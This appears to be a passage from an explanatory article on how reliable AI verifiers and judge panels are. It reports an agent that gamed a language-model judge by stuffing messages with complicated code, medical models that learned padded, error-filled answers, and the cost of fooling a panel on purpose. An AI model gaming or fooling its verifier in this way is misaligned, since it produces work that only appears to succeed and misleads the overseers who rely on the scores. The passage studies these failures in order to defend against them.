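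The strong verifier wrongly gave credit about a seventh as many times as the weak one. With the strong verifier, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, was still improving when training ended. With the weak verifier, that score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

However, both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. The most common was giving credit to an answer that met only one part of a multi-part requirement. Another was accepting an answer that was on topic but didn't make the required point. The two verifiers would therefore probably share many errors if they were used together as a panel.

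The three models on the reference panel may also share mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because a credit counted as wrong only if all three models rejected it. That is reasonable if the three are right when they agree, but results from Kohli and from Hossain and colleagues suggest that agreement among three leading models is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What the checklist leaves out

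Better verifiers fixed only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel members compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it.

The rubric explains much of this. About 90% of its weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a particular format. Less than 9% depended on the answer being accurate or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be padded, off the point or wrong.

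The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the new answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

This makes the rubric a coarse sensor. A short, accurate answer and a long one with the same required facts plus several errors can get nearly the same score. Ten judges who applied the rubric perfectly would all score the two answers this way. A sensor that measures something else, such as whether the claims are true, would help.

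The researchers didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric, so the link between the rubric's weights and the worse answers is only a correlation. They also ran each training setup only once, and the judges without the rubric were still AI models, which may be biased against long answers. A stronger verifier reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

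### One check that ended an exploit

Sometimes a single well-chosen sensor is enough. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks in a simulated phone, such as updating contacts or booking a cab. Its verifier compares what the agent did with a reference solution. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to judge the wording of messages.

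When the researchers used an early version of this verifier to train an agent, the agent learned to exploit the language model that acted as the judge. On search tasks, where the only thing to check was the final message, the agent filled that message with increasingly complicated code. The message contained no useful answer, but the code led the judge to accept it.

The researchers added a check on the style of the message, which was the same for every task. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. A second judge reading the message for the same purpose might have been confused too. The style check worked because it looked at something the fake got wrong. To keep cheating, an agent would have had to find a message that looked normal and still confused the judge.

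The exact checks also helped. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of those the full verifier accepted were real successes, compared with only 53% of those accepted by a language model judging everything by itself. The full verifier's result is better than any of the panels achieved by adding similar judges, although the tasks are different and the labelled runs did not come from an agent trained to fool the verifier.

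### The cost of fooling a panel on purpose

A correlation measured on ordinary items shows how often judges make mistakes together when nobody is trying to fool them. How hard it is to fool a panel deliberately depends on whether one trick works on several judges, which can happen even if their ordinary errors are independent.

Suppose a trick for fooling one judge costs 7, the same as falsifying one reading at the cistern. If every judge needs a different trick, winning a majority of nine takes five tricks and costs 35. If one trick works on five of the judges, winning a majority costs only 7, the same as fooling a single judge. The judges' errors could be equally correlated in both panels on ordinary items, because the trick might never turn up there by chance. Hossain and colleagues found a related problem: when they concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the measured correlation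 could go down even as the majority became less reliable.

Requiring a unanimous verdict would raise the cost of fooling the panel from 35 to 63 if every judge needs a separate trick, and from 7 to 35 if one trick fools five judges and the other four each need their own. But Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on only 319 of 1,000 ordinary items, so this rule could reject a lot of honest work.

A high correlation between judges' errors can also make a panel look easier to fool than it is. The judges may all make mistakes on the same ambiguous sentences, yet an attacker may still need a separate trick to get each one to accept a plainly false answer.

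Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers also did not predict whether a model would learn to exploit it in training. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of verifiers for robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) say that an average error rate may be good enough for choosing among existing results, but a verifier that supplies the reward must have no weakness that a search can reach.

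Wan and colleagues suggest scoring a model before and after training, using both the verifier that trained it and a held-out panel. If the verifier's score rises by 40 points and the panel's by 10, a quarter of the gain shows up in the panel's score. That fraction would be too high if the panel shared blind spots with the verifier. To measure how much work faking takes, researchers would need another experiment, in which an attacker tries to fool one judge, then three, then nine, and they record the work each attempt takes.
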